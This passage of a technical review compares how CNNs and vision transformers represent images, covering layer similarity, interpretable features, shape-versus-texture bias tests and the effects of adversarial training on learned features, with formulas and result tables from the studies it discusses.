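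They also checked whether people had given neighbouring images the same names, as a measure of how far a layer groups images by meaning.

| Model | Architecture | Training task | Low-level grouping in late layers | Grouping by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Classification | Much weaker | Grows with depth |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | Classification | Much weaker | Grows with depth |
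| DINOv2 | Transformer | Self-supervised | Stays strong | Grows with depth |
| iGPT | Transformer | Predicting the next pixel | Stays strong | Low, highest in the middle |

ViT and ConvNeXt, which have the same training objective but different architectures, behave alike, while the three transformers all behave differently. So for this property, the training task appears to matter more than whether the network uses attention or convolution. This is plausible because a classifier doesn't need the colour of the lawn once it has recognised the dog, whereas a model that predicts pixels still needs the colour to produce its output.

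Classifiers may lose less low-level information than the table suggests. Mahaut and Baroni describe them as discarding it, but their test measures which images are close together, so it establishes a difference in geometry and not in what can be decoded. A late layer could still encode colour too weakly to affect the nearest neighbours, and a weighted sum of units might recover it.

DINOv2's late layers seem to hold information that the other models lack. They predicted neighbours in ViT with an imbalance of 0.4 or less, compared with about 0.6 in the reverse direction (lower is better). DINOv2 also has wider layers and more than three times as many parameters as ViT or ConvNeXt, so it may just have the capacity to keep more information. A comparison of four models can't separate the effects of training objective, model size and training data, and a comparison of 162 models is better suited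 to isolating the effect of architecture.

### Features with counterparts in CNNs

Similar layers could still contain different features, so researchers have also looked at individual units and directions. Ghiasi and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to generate images that strongly activate chosen units. In ViTs, early units responded most strongly to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects, as in CNNs.

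The method produced clear images for the hidden units of the MLPs, but uninterpretable patterns for units in the attention heads' queries, keys and values. There are four times as many MLP hidden units, and Ghiasi and colleagues think the extra units let the network represent its features separately. The hidden units also have their own nonlinearity, unlike the class-token coordinates in which Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes.

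In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) measured the order in which features appear in four ViTs and a ResNet50. They automatically labelled each unit with the English word that best described the images that activated it. They kept only the better-than-average labels in each layer, which left about 310 to 330 of 768 units per layer in the ViTs.

Colours dominated the first layer of every ViT, and in one ViT, 19 units in that layer had the label "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. The number of different labels roughly doubled from early to late layers. ResNet50 showed the same pattern. A ViT's design doesn't force it to begin with simple features, so this suggests that building complex features from simple ones is useful for the task and doesn't depend on the small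 filters of CNNs.

In the middle layers, ResNet50 had more texture units, while the ViTs had more units for objects and natural things. This would fit the stronger shape bias that other studies report in ViTs. But in one of the four ViTs, which was trained to fill in hidden patches, almost half the labelled middle-layer units were for textures and materials. The difference may therefore come partly from the training objective.

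Training on captions also affects which features a ViT learns. In CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled units in late layers concerned activities such as golf or cooking, far more than in the other ViTs. Ghiasi and colleagues found CLIP units for even more abstract themes, including music and death, while the vision-only models mostly had units for physical objects and shapes.

Curve detectors offer a more exact comparison, because researchers know how InceptionV1 builds them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced which earlier features a ViT uses to detect the upper half of a curve. It estimated the influence of an earlier feature u, acting through a later feature d, as

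I(u→d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the activation of the curve feature, and u′ is the median value of u. The estimate is how much m would fall if u were set to u′ and the change affected m only through d.

In the ViT, colour-contrast features fed a line detector. The line detector fed a simple curve detector, which helped form a more complex one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in the same order. Curve features in DINOv2 and CLIP also drew on lines at different angles.

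This goes further than showing that both architectures have curve detectors, but it doesn't show that they use the same algorithm. InceptionV1's algorithm depends on where the weights sit along the curve. The ViT analysis averages each feature over all patches and bypasses the attention layers, so it can't show how the ViT joins pieces of a curve in different patches.

### Features without clear counterparts

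The early features of ViTs are often tied to the patch grid, like the corner detector that fails when a corner spans two patches. The same study found other early features that respond to position. Each is active in a particular row, column or patch, almost regardless of what the image shows, and together they cover the whole image. ViTs can form such features easily because they receive a code for each patch's position. The researchers compare these features to the position features of language models.

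CNNs don't receive a position code as ViTs do, but they can still learn about position, as Xie and colleagues showed with ResNets that estimate where an object is. Position information therefore isn't unique to ViTs, though dedicated position features in the first few layers may be. In the ViT's deeper layers, these features become more diffuse and combine with other features. In one case, they helped form a feature for the left side of an object, which is closer to something a CNN might also learn.

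The middle layers are the hardest to compare. The study's annotators labelled 6,600 features from three ViTs and found middle-layer features harder to interpret than early or late ones. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. The single-word labels used by Dorszewski and colleagues would miss many such features, so they may make the architectures look more alike than they are.

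None of these studies matched individual ViT features to CNN features by comparing their responses to the same images. A ViT has a feature for the foreheads of many kinds of animal, and InceptionV1 has a dog-head detector, but it is unclear whether either feature has a close match in the other network. Shared categories such as "colour" or "animal" are therefore good evidence that the networks process images in the same order, but much weaker evidence that they have the same features.

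## Whether networks rely on texture or shape

Two networks can both recognise a photograph of a cat, one mainly from its fur and the other mainly from its outline. These cues nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so researchers have made images that separate them. The first results suggested that CNNs rely on texture far more than people do, and somewhat more than ViTs do. Later studies dispute how large these differences really are. Whether networks that rely on different cues also have different features is a separate question.

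### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced what became the standard test. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They then combined pairs of images by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until it meets two conditions inside a CNN. Its activations have to resemble those of the object photograph, which preserves the outline, and the relations between its filters have to resemble those of the texture image. For filters i and j in one layer, that relation is

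Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of filter i at position p. Because the sum covers all positions, G records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The result might be a cat's outline covered in elephant skin.

The researchers made 1,280 such images. People saw each one for a fraction of a second and picked one of the 16 categories, and the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same categories. If S answers match the shape and T answers match the texture, then

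shape bias = S / (S + T)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network in which Olah and colleagues found curve and dog-head detectors. A network can therefore have such features and still classify images mostly by texture.

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither shape nor texture. Suppose a model gives 180 shape answers and 420 texture answers on 1,000 images. Its shape bias is 180/600, or 30%. A second model with 30 shape answers and 70 texture answers has the same shape bias, but it is much worse at recognising what is in the images. It matches neither cue on 900 of them, compared with 400 for the first model.

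To test whether the architecture causes the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This made texture almost useless for identifying the class but kept most outlines intact. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

Networks have much less need to learn outlines when trained on ordinary ImageNet than when trained on repainted images. Tests with BagNets, ResNet-like networks whose units each depend on only a small square of the image, showed this. With squares 9 pixels wide, the network's top five predictions included the correct class for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10% of repainted ones, even after training on repainted images.

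### What changes the score

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced part of the texture bias to random cropping, a routine training step. It cuts a piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop of a dog can show plenty of fur but not the dog's outline. When the researchers cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four CNNs they tested. In ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

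Other changes to the training images had a larger combined effect. This table shows the results for ResNet-50 as Hermann and colleagues added one after another.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
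| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by SimCLR, which matches altered images as MoCo does, scored 37.0%. This was higher than the score from ordinary supervised training, but lower than the 40.4% scored by a network trained with labels and the same alterations.

CNNs can also learn shape readily when the task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

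The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models and found a higher shape bias in ViTs than in most standard CNNs. Adversarial training also raised shape bias. But when Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. Their attention layers covered only a small neighbourhood, so the result may not apply to ViTs, but it suggests that attention by itself doesn't produce a preference for shape.

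Very large ViTs come much closer to people in how much they rely on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a version of ViT-22B, then the largest vision transformer. The model was also trained on about 4 billion images, so its high score may be due to its size, its training data or both.

Adding a language model doesn't reliably increase shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images. One version of InstructBLIP had a shape bias of 68.2%, while GPT-4V had one of the lowest in the study. Shape bias had no clear relationship with the size of the language model.

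A small network trained on a different schedule can match or exceed ViT-22B's score. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) modelled the schedule on how human sight develops from birth to age 25. The training images start out blurred, with little colour and no low-contrast detail, and all three limits ease as training goes on. In the main version, one epoch stands for about two months of life. The test images are always sharp.

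On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Under the new schedule, its shape bias was 0.70, 0.83 or 0.90, depending on the settings. The version with a shape bias of 0.70 was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0%, but the 0.83 version was 4.3 percentage points less accurate. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including ViTs.

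Lu and colleagues then tested the three limits separately. The contrast limit alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while blur alone gave only 0.41. Their explanation is that high-contrast detail mostly carries an object's overall structure, whereas low-contrast detail carries texture. Shape bias was also markedly lower when the researchers shuffled the stages in time, so that the network received the same range of alterations in no particular order.

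Taken at face value, these scores are evidence against a fixed difference between CNNs and ViTs. Scores for one CNN design, ResNet-50, range from about 20% to 90% depending on its training, a wider spread than the usual gap between the two architectures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the original conclusion. They have three objections to the way Geirhos and colleagues tested it:

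- The texture cue contains more than texture, because colours and pieces of outline come with it.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a CNN that pools evidence across the image receives much more of it.
- People chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their alternative removes one cue from a photograph and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 800 images from 16 categories of the same kind. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the tiles, using 9 tiles for global shape and 36 for local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on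 the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
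| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the researchers removed most of the texture from images, but only 28% when they cut the images into 36 tiles and shuffled them. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs depend on local shape, the form of an object's parts. Modern training removed much of that dependence, and the ViT's results were close to those of the modern ResNet-50. On this evidence too, training explains more of the difference than the choice between attention and convolution. It doesn't explain all of it, since EfficientNet, another CNN with modern training, kept only 24% of its accuracy in the same shuffling test.

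The comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the researchers suppressed texture less than shape. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine variation that they use to measure texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a quarter of the edge structure. One would therefore expect at least part of the smaller drop in performance for texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. They did find similar patterns with other ways of suppressing each cue, however. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

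The two tests also measure different things, so a network can favour texture in one and lose little accuracy without it in the other. For example, a network might give a class 1 point if the shape matches and 2 points if the texture matches. It would classify a cat's outline with elephant skin as an elephant, by 2 points to 1, so its shape bias would be zero. But it would still classify a cat without any texture as a cat, by 1 point to 0, so removing texture wouldn't lower its accuracy.

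Burgert and colleagues therefore have good evidence that CNNs don't need texture to recognise ordinary objects. That evidence doesn't fully support their title, because a network may still classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. It is also unclear whether the cue-conflict images measure that preference properly.

### Problems with the images and the score

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape and texture cues in cue-conflict images carry only the information they are meant to. If the shape cue carries shape, the classes that networks recognise well from it should also be the ones they recognise well from silhouettes and edge drawings. The texture cue should show no such relationship. Success on the shape cue was related mainly to success on edge drawings and hardly to success on silhouettes. Success on the texture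 cue was also related to success on these pure shape images, because the texture cue contained shape information too.

Some of this leakage was there from the start. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, as the texture. A network that answers "bottle" to such an image counts as following texture, even if it recognised the outline of one of the small bottles.

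The images are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. In some images one cue obscures the other, as when elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard.

Limiting the networks to the test's 16 categories also changes the result. When the standard CNNs could choose from all their classes, they matched the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, on average. With only the 16 categories, they matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. If these averages were counts for a single network, its shape bias would be 16% with all the classes and 40% with the 16 categories. With all the classes, the networks matched neither cue on about three quarters of the images, like the second model in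 the worked example.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clocks, are recognisable mainly by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. Each image presents one cue by itself. Instead of counting correct answers, they use the rank r of the correct class among all the network's classes:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

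If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Shape and texture get separate scores, so a network can do well or badly on both. To measure preference, the researchers also report the shape score as a share of the two scores' sum.

By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 relied almost equally on texture and shape, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. CLIP-style models and DINOv2 relied more on shape. Among transformers trained on ImageNet, Swin and CMT, which add more local processing to the ViT design, were more sensitive to shape than plain ViTs. On the cue-conflict test, CMT's shape bias had been close to that of plain ViTs, and Swin's had been lower.

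On the cue-conflict images, the more accurate networks relied more on texture among ResNet-50s, but more on shape across different architectures. REFINED-BIAS also resolves this contradiction, because the more accurate networks relied more on shape in both comparisons.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture scores come from different categories, so a network's apparent preference could reflect how well it learned particular categories, such as clocks or strawberries. Each image has only one cue, so the test measures how well a network can use that cue, not which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that certain training methods had the effects they expected, which is weak support if those expectations are in doubt. Their criticisms of the original images don't depend on REFINED-BIAS, though, and are enough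 to make small differences in shape bias hard to interpret.

### Recognising the arrangement of the parts

Even a network that reliably prefers shape could be recognising a part, such as a beak or a wheel, rather than the object's overall form. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, so the pieces alone don't show which object is pictured. In one pair, for example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

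The pairs came from an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. At every step, the researchers combined the generator's correction for the first arrangement with its correction for the second, so the same pieces gradually came to form either object.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of image pairs in which a model names both objects correctly. The two images in a pair contain the same pieces in different arrangements, so a model that ignores arrangement gives the same answer twice and can't get both right. With nine categories, random guessing gives a score of 1/9², or about 1.2%.

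Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and a supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6%, so attention alone gave only a modest advantage. A SigLIP model of the same size, trained with captions, scored 77.8%, although it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ViT. A DINOv2 model scored 61.1%. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so models probably don't solve the test by looking at the seams between neighbouring pieces.

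Across all the models, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted images, adversarial training, and a method that silences all but the most active units in each layer all greatly increased shape bias but had little to no effect on the anagram score. These methods may make a network ignore texture without making it better at combining parts.

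Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with a different test, in which the layout of a natural scene forms a simple shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images identified the hidden shape only 14.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The version of their own network with the strongest shape bias reached 36.2%.

The anagrams look like black paintings on a grey background, which could favour SigLIP and DINOv2 if their training images were more varied than ImageNet's photographs. The anagram score also correlated with accuracy on noisy images (0.81), so it may partly reflect a general ability to handle unusual pictures. But when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 attend only to patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. When they blocked only those nearby patches, it hardly changed. The supervised ViT depended less on distant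 patches.

### Whether different biases mean different features

Shape bias describes a network's answers, so on its own it is weak evidence about the network's internal features. For example, swapping the weights in the network with 1 point for shape and 2 for texture raises its shape bias from zero to 100%, although its shape and texture detectors stay the same.

Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 and trained linear classifiers on their activations to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture, even though AlexNet itself mostly classified the images by texture. Using ResNet-50's last convolutional stage, they reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

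In both networks, shape became harder to decode in the layers after that point. Part of the texture bias therefore seems to arise near the output, in how the last layers weigh and discard information that earlier layers extracted. Networks with very different biases could still share most of their features, but this result doesn't prove it, because the same information can be decoded from different features.

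ViTs hold more general shape information. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear classifiers on 25 ViTs to tell whether a patch belongs to the main object or to the background. The researchers then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours and applied the same classifiers without retraining them. For several models, accuracy didn't fall. The classifiers also tended to label enclosed and convex regions as objects, as people do, even when the shapes were meaningless.

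Most ViTs trained to recognise objects did noticeably worse on the altered images, though still better than a guess based on a patch's position. Those trained to fill in hidden parts of an image tended to do best, and larger models usually did better than smaller ones. ViTs with random weights did much worse than trained ones even on ordinary photographs, so the ability is learned. The information was strongest in the middle layers. ViTs can therefore differ in how much they use shape to separate objects, and the training task is one likely reason.

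Differences in weighting also can't fully explain the anagram results. Doshi and colleagues measured how similarly a model represents two images made of the same pieces, and compared this with two images of the same object made of different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a large ViT trained with captions, shared pieces mattered most in the early layers. Just past the middle, its representations of the same object started to become more similar, and by the last layer shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than the shared object in every layer. The models therefore differ throughout the second half of the network, not only in the final readout.

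VGG-19, a CNN, also differs from ViTs in how it represents textures without objects. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three ViTs (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT) using information imbalance, converted to a score where 1 means two models agree on which images are nearest neighbours and 0 means one model's neighbours don't help predict the other's. In their best-matching layers, VGG-19 and the ViTs scored about 0.75 on photographs of objects and about 0.5 on natural textures, and they matched only weakly on simpler artificial textures. The ViTs agreed strongly with one another on all three types of image.

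de Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture drives the difference. With only one CNN, and an old one, the cause could equally be its training. But the result does suggest that comparisons based only on photographs of objects, like many of those in the universality literature, may overstate how much CNNs and ViTs have in common.

Networks agree much better in their mistakes. In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues measured whether two models fail on the same images more often than their accuracy would predict:

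κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of images by chance, so agreement on 95% gives a κ of about 0.47. On sketches, most models' errors were highly consistent with one another, whether the models were CNNs or ViTs and whether or not they were trained with labels. People made different errors, although a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images made errors more like people's.

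Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data converge because they exploit the same shortcuts in it. If so, two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a repainted version that changes only the textures of the photographs and keeps their labels, should agree less than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same images. They found evidence for this. How universal the networks appear therefore depends heavily on whether the repainted images count as "similar data".

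## How adversarial training changes the features a network learns

To recognise objects in photographs, ordinary networks use certain patterns that people usually can't see. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on these patterns, much as training on repainted images stops it from relying on texture. The network then learns different features, starting in the first layers, where the evidence for universality is otherwise strongest.

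### The training objective

Standard training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L_θ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The alteration δ is a small change to the image's pixels, and Δ is the set of all alterations within the size limit ε. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version of the image. E averages this loss over the training images, and the outer minimization searches for weights that make the average as low as possible.

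Researchers usually limit the size of δ by capping either the change to any single pixel value or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first cap is often 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white. The second lets some pixels change more if others change less.

Finding the exact worst alteration is impractical, so most studies approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, then changes the pixels slightly to raise it. If the total change exceeds the limit, the method shrinks it to fit, then repeats the process. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used seven of these steps for every training image in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, which makes training take several times as much computation.

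Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. The standard ResNet-50 in that study correctly classified 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet images and 0.4% of adversarially altered ones. The robust version correctly classified 57.9% of the ordinary images and 36.1% of the altered ones. Some differences between the features of standard and robust models could therefore arise because the robust model has learned to classify ordinary images less well.

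### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave an influential account of what adversarial training removes. They consider a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

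E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst allowed alteration:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under the worst alteration its average agreement with the label becomes negative.

For example, suppose that each of an image's 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than the overall mean in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel barely helps to tell the classes apart, but the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so checking whether it is above or below the overall mean gives the right class about 84% of the time. An adversary can reduce this to 16% by shifting every pixel 0.02 in the wrong direction, which is a fiftieth of each pixel's standard deviation.

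Standard training has no reason to avoid such a feature, because it rewards anything that predicts the label. Adversarial training penalises it. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect for two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points around opposite centres. If the directions vary independently, a standard classifier divides the class difference μ along each direction by the variance σ² there, so it gives great weight to directions with little random variation. Adversarial training replaces σ² with

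σᵣ² = σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows from zero as ε increases. With 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.14, and the weight on that direction falls to about a fourteenth. A variance of 1 becomes about 1.19, which lowers the weight by only 16%. In this model, then, adversarial training turns non-robust features down gradually.

#### Training on images with the wrong labels

To show that real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only these features predicted the label. They took a photograph, chose another class, altered the pixels slightly until a standard model classified the photograph as that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture that people would still call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

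| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and labelled with it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class and labelled with it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. In the random version, a little information from visible features may have leaked into the labels. The fixed version avoids this problem because if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats and score worse than chance. The 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, must therefore come from the faint patterns that the alterations added.

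The experiment also supports a kind of universality, since standard networks, unlike robust ones, appear to share features that people can't see. Adversarial images made for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks learn similar non-robust features. They trained five architectures on fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

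#### Objections to this account

Some adversarial images don't use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network couldn't learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. Non-robust features should recur across networks, but bugs would presumably vary.

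Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way natural features are, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. If so, standard and robust models may differ more in how much they rely on small details than in what they detect.

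### Image inversion

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested what the penultimate layer responds to by looking for different images that produce the same activations. Let R(x) be the penultimate activations for image x. The method, called image inversion, has four steps:

1. Choose a target image x₂, such as a dog, and record R(x₂).
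2. Choose an unrelated source image x₁, such as a frog.
3. Measure the distance ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖, starting with δ = 0, and calculate how each pixel affects it.
4. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the distance, and repeat until it stops falling.

When an image of a frog was altered until its representation in a standard ResNet-50 nearly matched that of a dog image, it still looked like the frog. The same procedure with a robust ResNet-50 produced an image that looked like the dog. The robust network also gave images that resembled the target when the starting point was random noise, and when the target belonged to a class absent from the network's training data.

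These results rely on people judging pictures by eye, but Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far the source image had to change for its representation to come close to the target's. A small change was enough for the standard model, while the robust model required one much larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training had therefore altered how the network responds to images well outside the range of changes it was trained on.

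The standard model represents the altered frog and the dog almost identically. The robust model should still place the altered frog near the original frog, because the alteration is small. Inversion thus reveals that two networks could represent this pair completely differently even if they represent every photograph in a test set very similarly.

To make training images, Ilyas and colleagues started from a randomly chosen image for each photograph and adjusted it until its representation in a robust model matched the photograph's. They then gave the new image the photograph's label. A network trained on these images in the standard way became fairly robust without any adversarial training. When they used a standard model to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The features that make a model robust can therefore be passed on through the training images,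 including to networks with a different architecture.

### Smoother filters and simpler units

Chen and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of three CNNs trained on ImageNet. For the tests with shuffled tiles and silhouettes, they used only photographs that both versions had originally classified correctly, which reduces the problem of unequal accuracy. Each table cell gives the standard model's result first, then the robust model's.

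| Measure | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
| Accuracy with tiles shuffled | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |
| Roughness of filters | 110.2 → 63.6 | 36.5 → 22.8 | 18.4 → 20.0 |

The shape bias scores come from the cue-conflict test and share its weaknesses, but the other two tests of shape also suggest that robust models rely more on shape than standard models do. Robust models lost more accuracy when shuffling destroyed the overall outline, and less when only the outline remained. However, the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on photographs repainted in random styles, which lack their original texture.

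Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, searched for a small set of pixels that would make a network predict a chosen class when pasted onto images of other classes. For standard models, these pixels formed abstract shapes with some texture, while for adversarially trained models the shapes were simpler.

Total variation, the roughness measure in the table, adds up the differences between neighbouring weights in a filter. Adversarial training lowered it by about 40% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, so the training doesn't always make filters smoother. In AlexNet's first layer, the robust filters looked like smoother versions of the standard ones, and many edge detectors had lost their colour. Smooth filters average over neighbouring pixels, which cancels fine noise. Adding random noise to the images made the standard AlexNet's first-layer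 activations rougher but hardly changed the robust network's.

Chen and colleagues also labelled each unit with the concept whose location in annotated images best matched the unit's activations. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units and 34% more texture units than the standard version, but 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer object-part units. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog units and 40 more sky units. Increases in colour and texture units were often larger in higher layers. The drop in dog units is some evidence against strong universality, because Olah and colleagues described dog detectors among the deep features of the standard GoogLeNet.

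Adversarially trained (robust) models have more texture units than standard models but rely more on shape, which seems odd. Chen and colleagues investigated this by switching off one unit at a time and counting how many shape and texture answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, texture units mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, they mattered about equally for both. One unit in the standard network, labelled "spiralled", helped it recognise clocks and cars by their round outlines. A unit's label may therefore be a poor guide to how the network uses it, and counts of labelled units are only rough evidence about which features two networks share.

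Like adversarial training, training on repainted images gave a ResNet-50 more colour and texture units and fewer object units than a standard one. Further training on ordinary ImageNet largely reversed this and brought back the texture bias. The features a network learns seem to depend on which cues are reliable in its training images, even when the architecture and the classes stay the same.

### Whether robust features are easier to interpret

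Engstrom and colleagues found that features in a robust model are easier to visualise. Starting from a photograph or random noise, they generated images that strongly activate one unit in the penultimate layer. In standard models, these images usually looked meaningless or still resembled the starting image. In robust models, the images showed recognisable things, and a given unit produced the same concept from different starting points. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so it wasn't just a product of the method.

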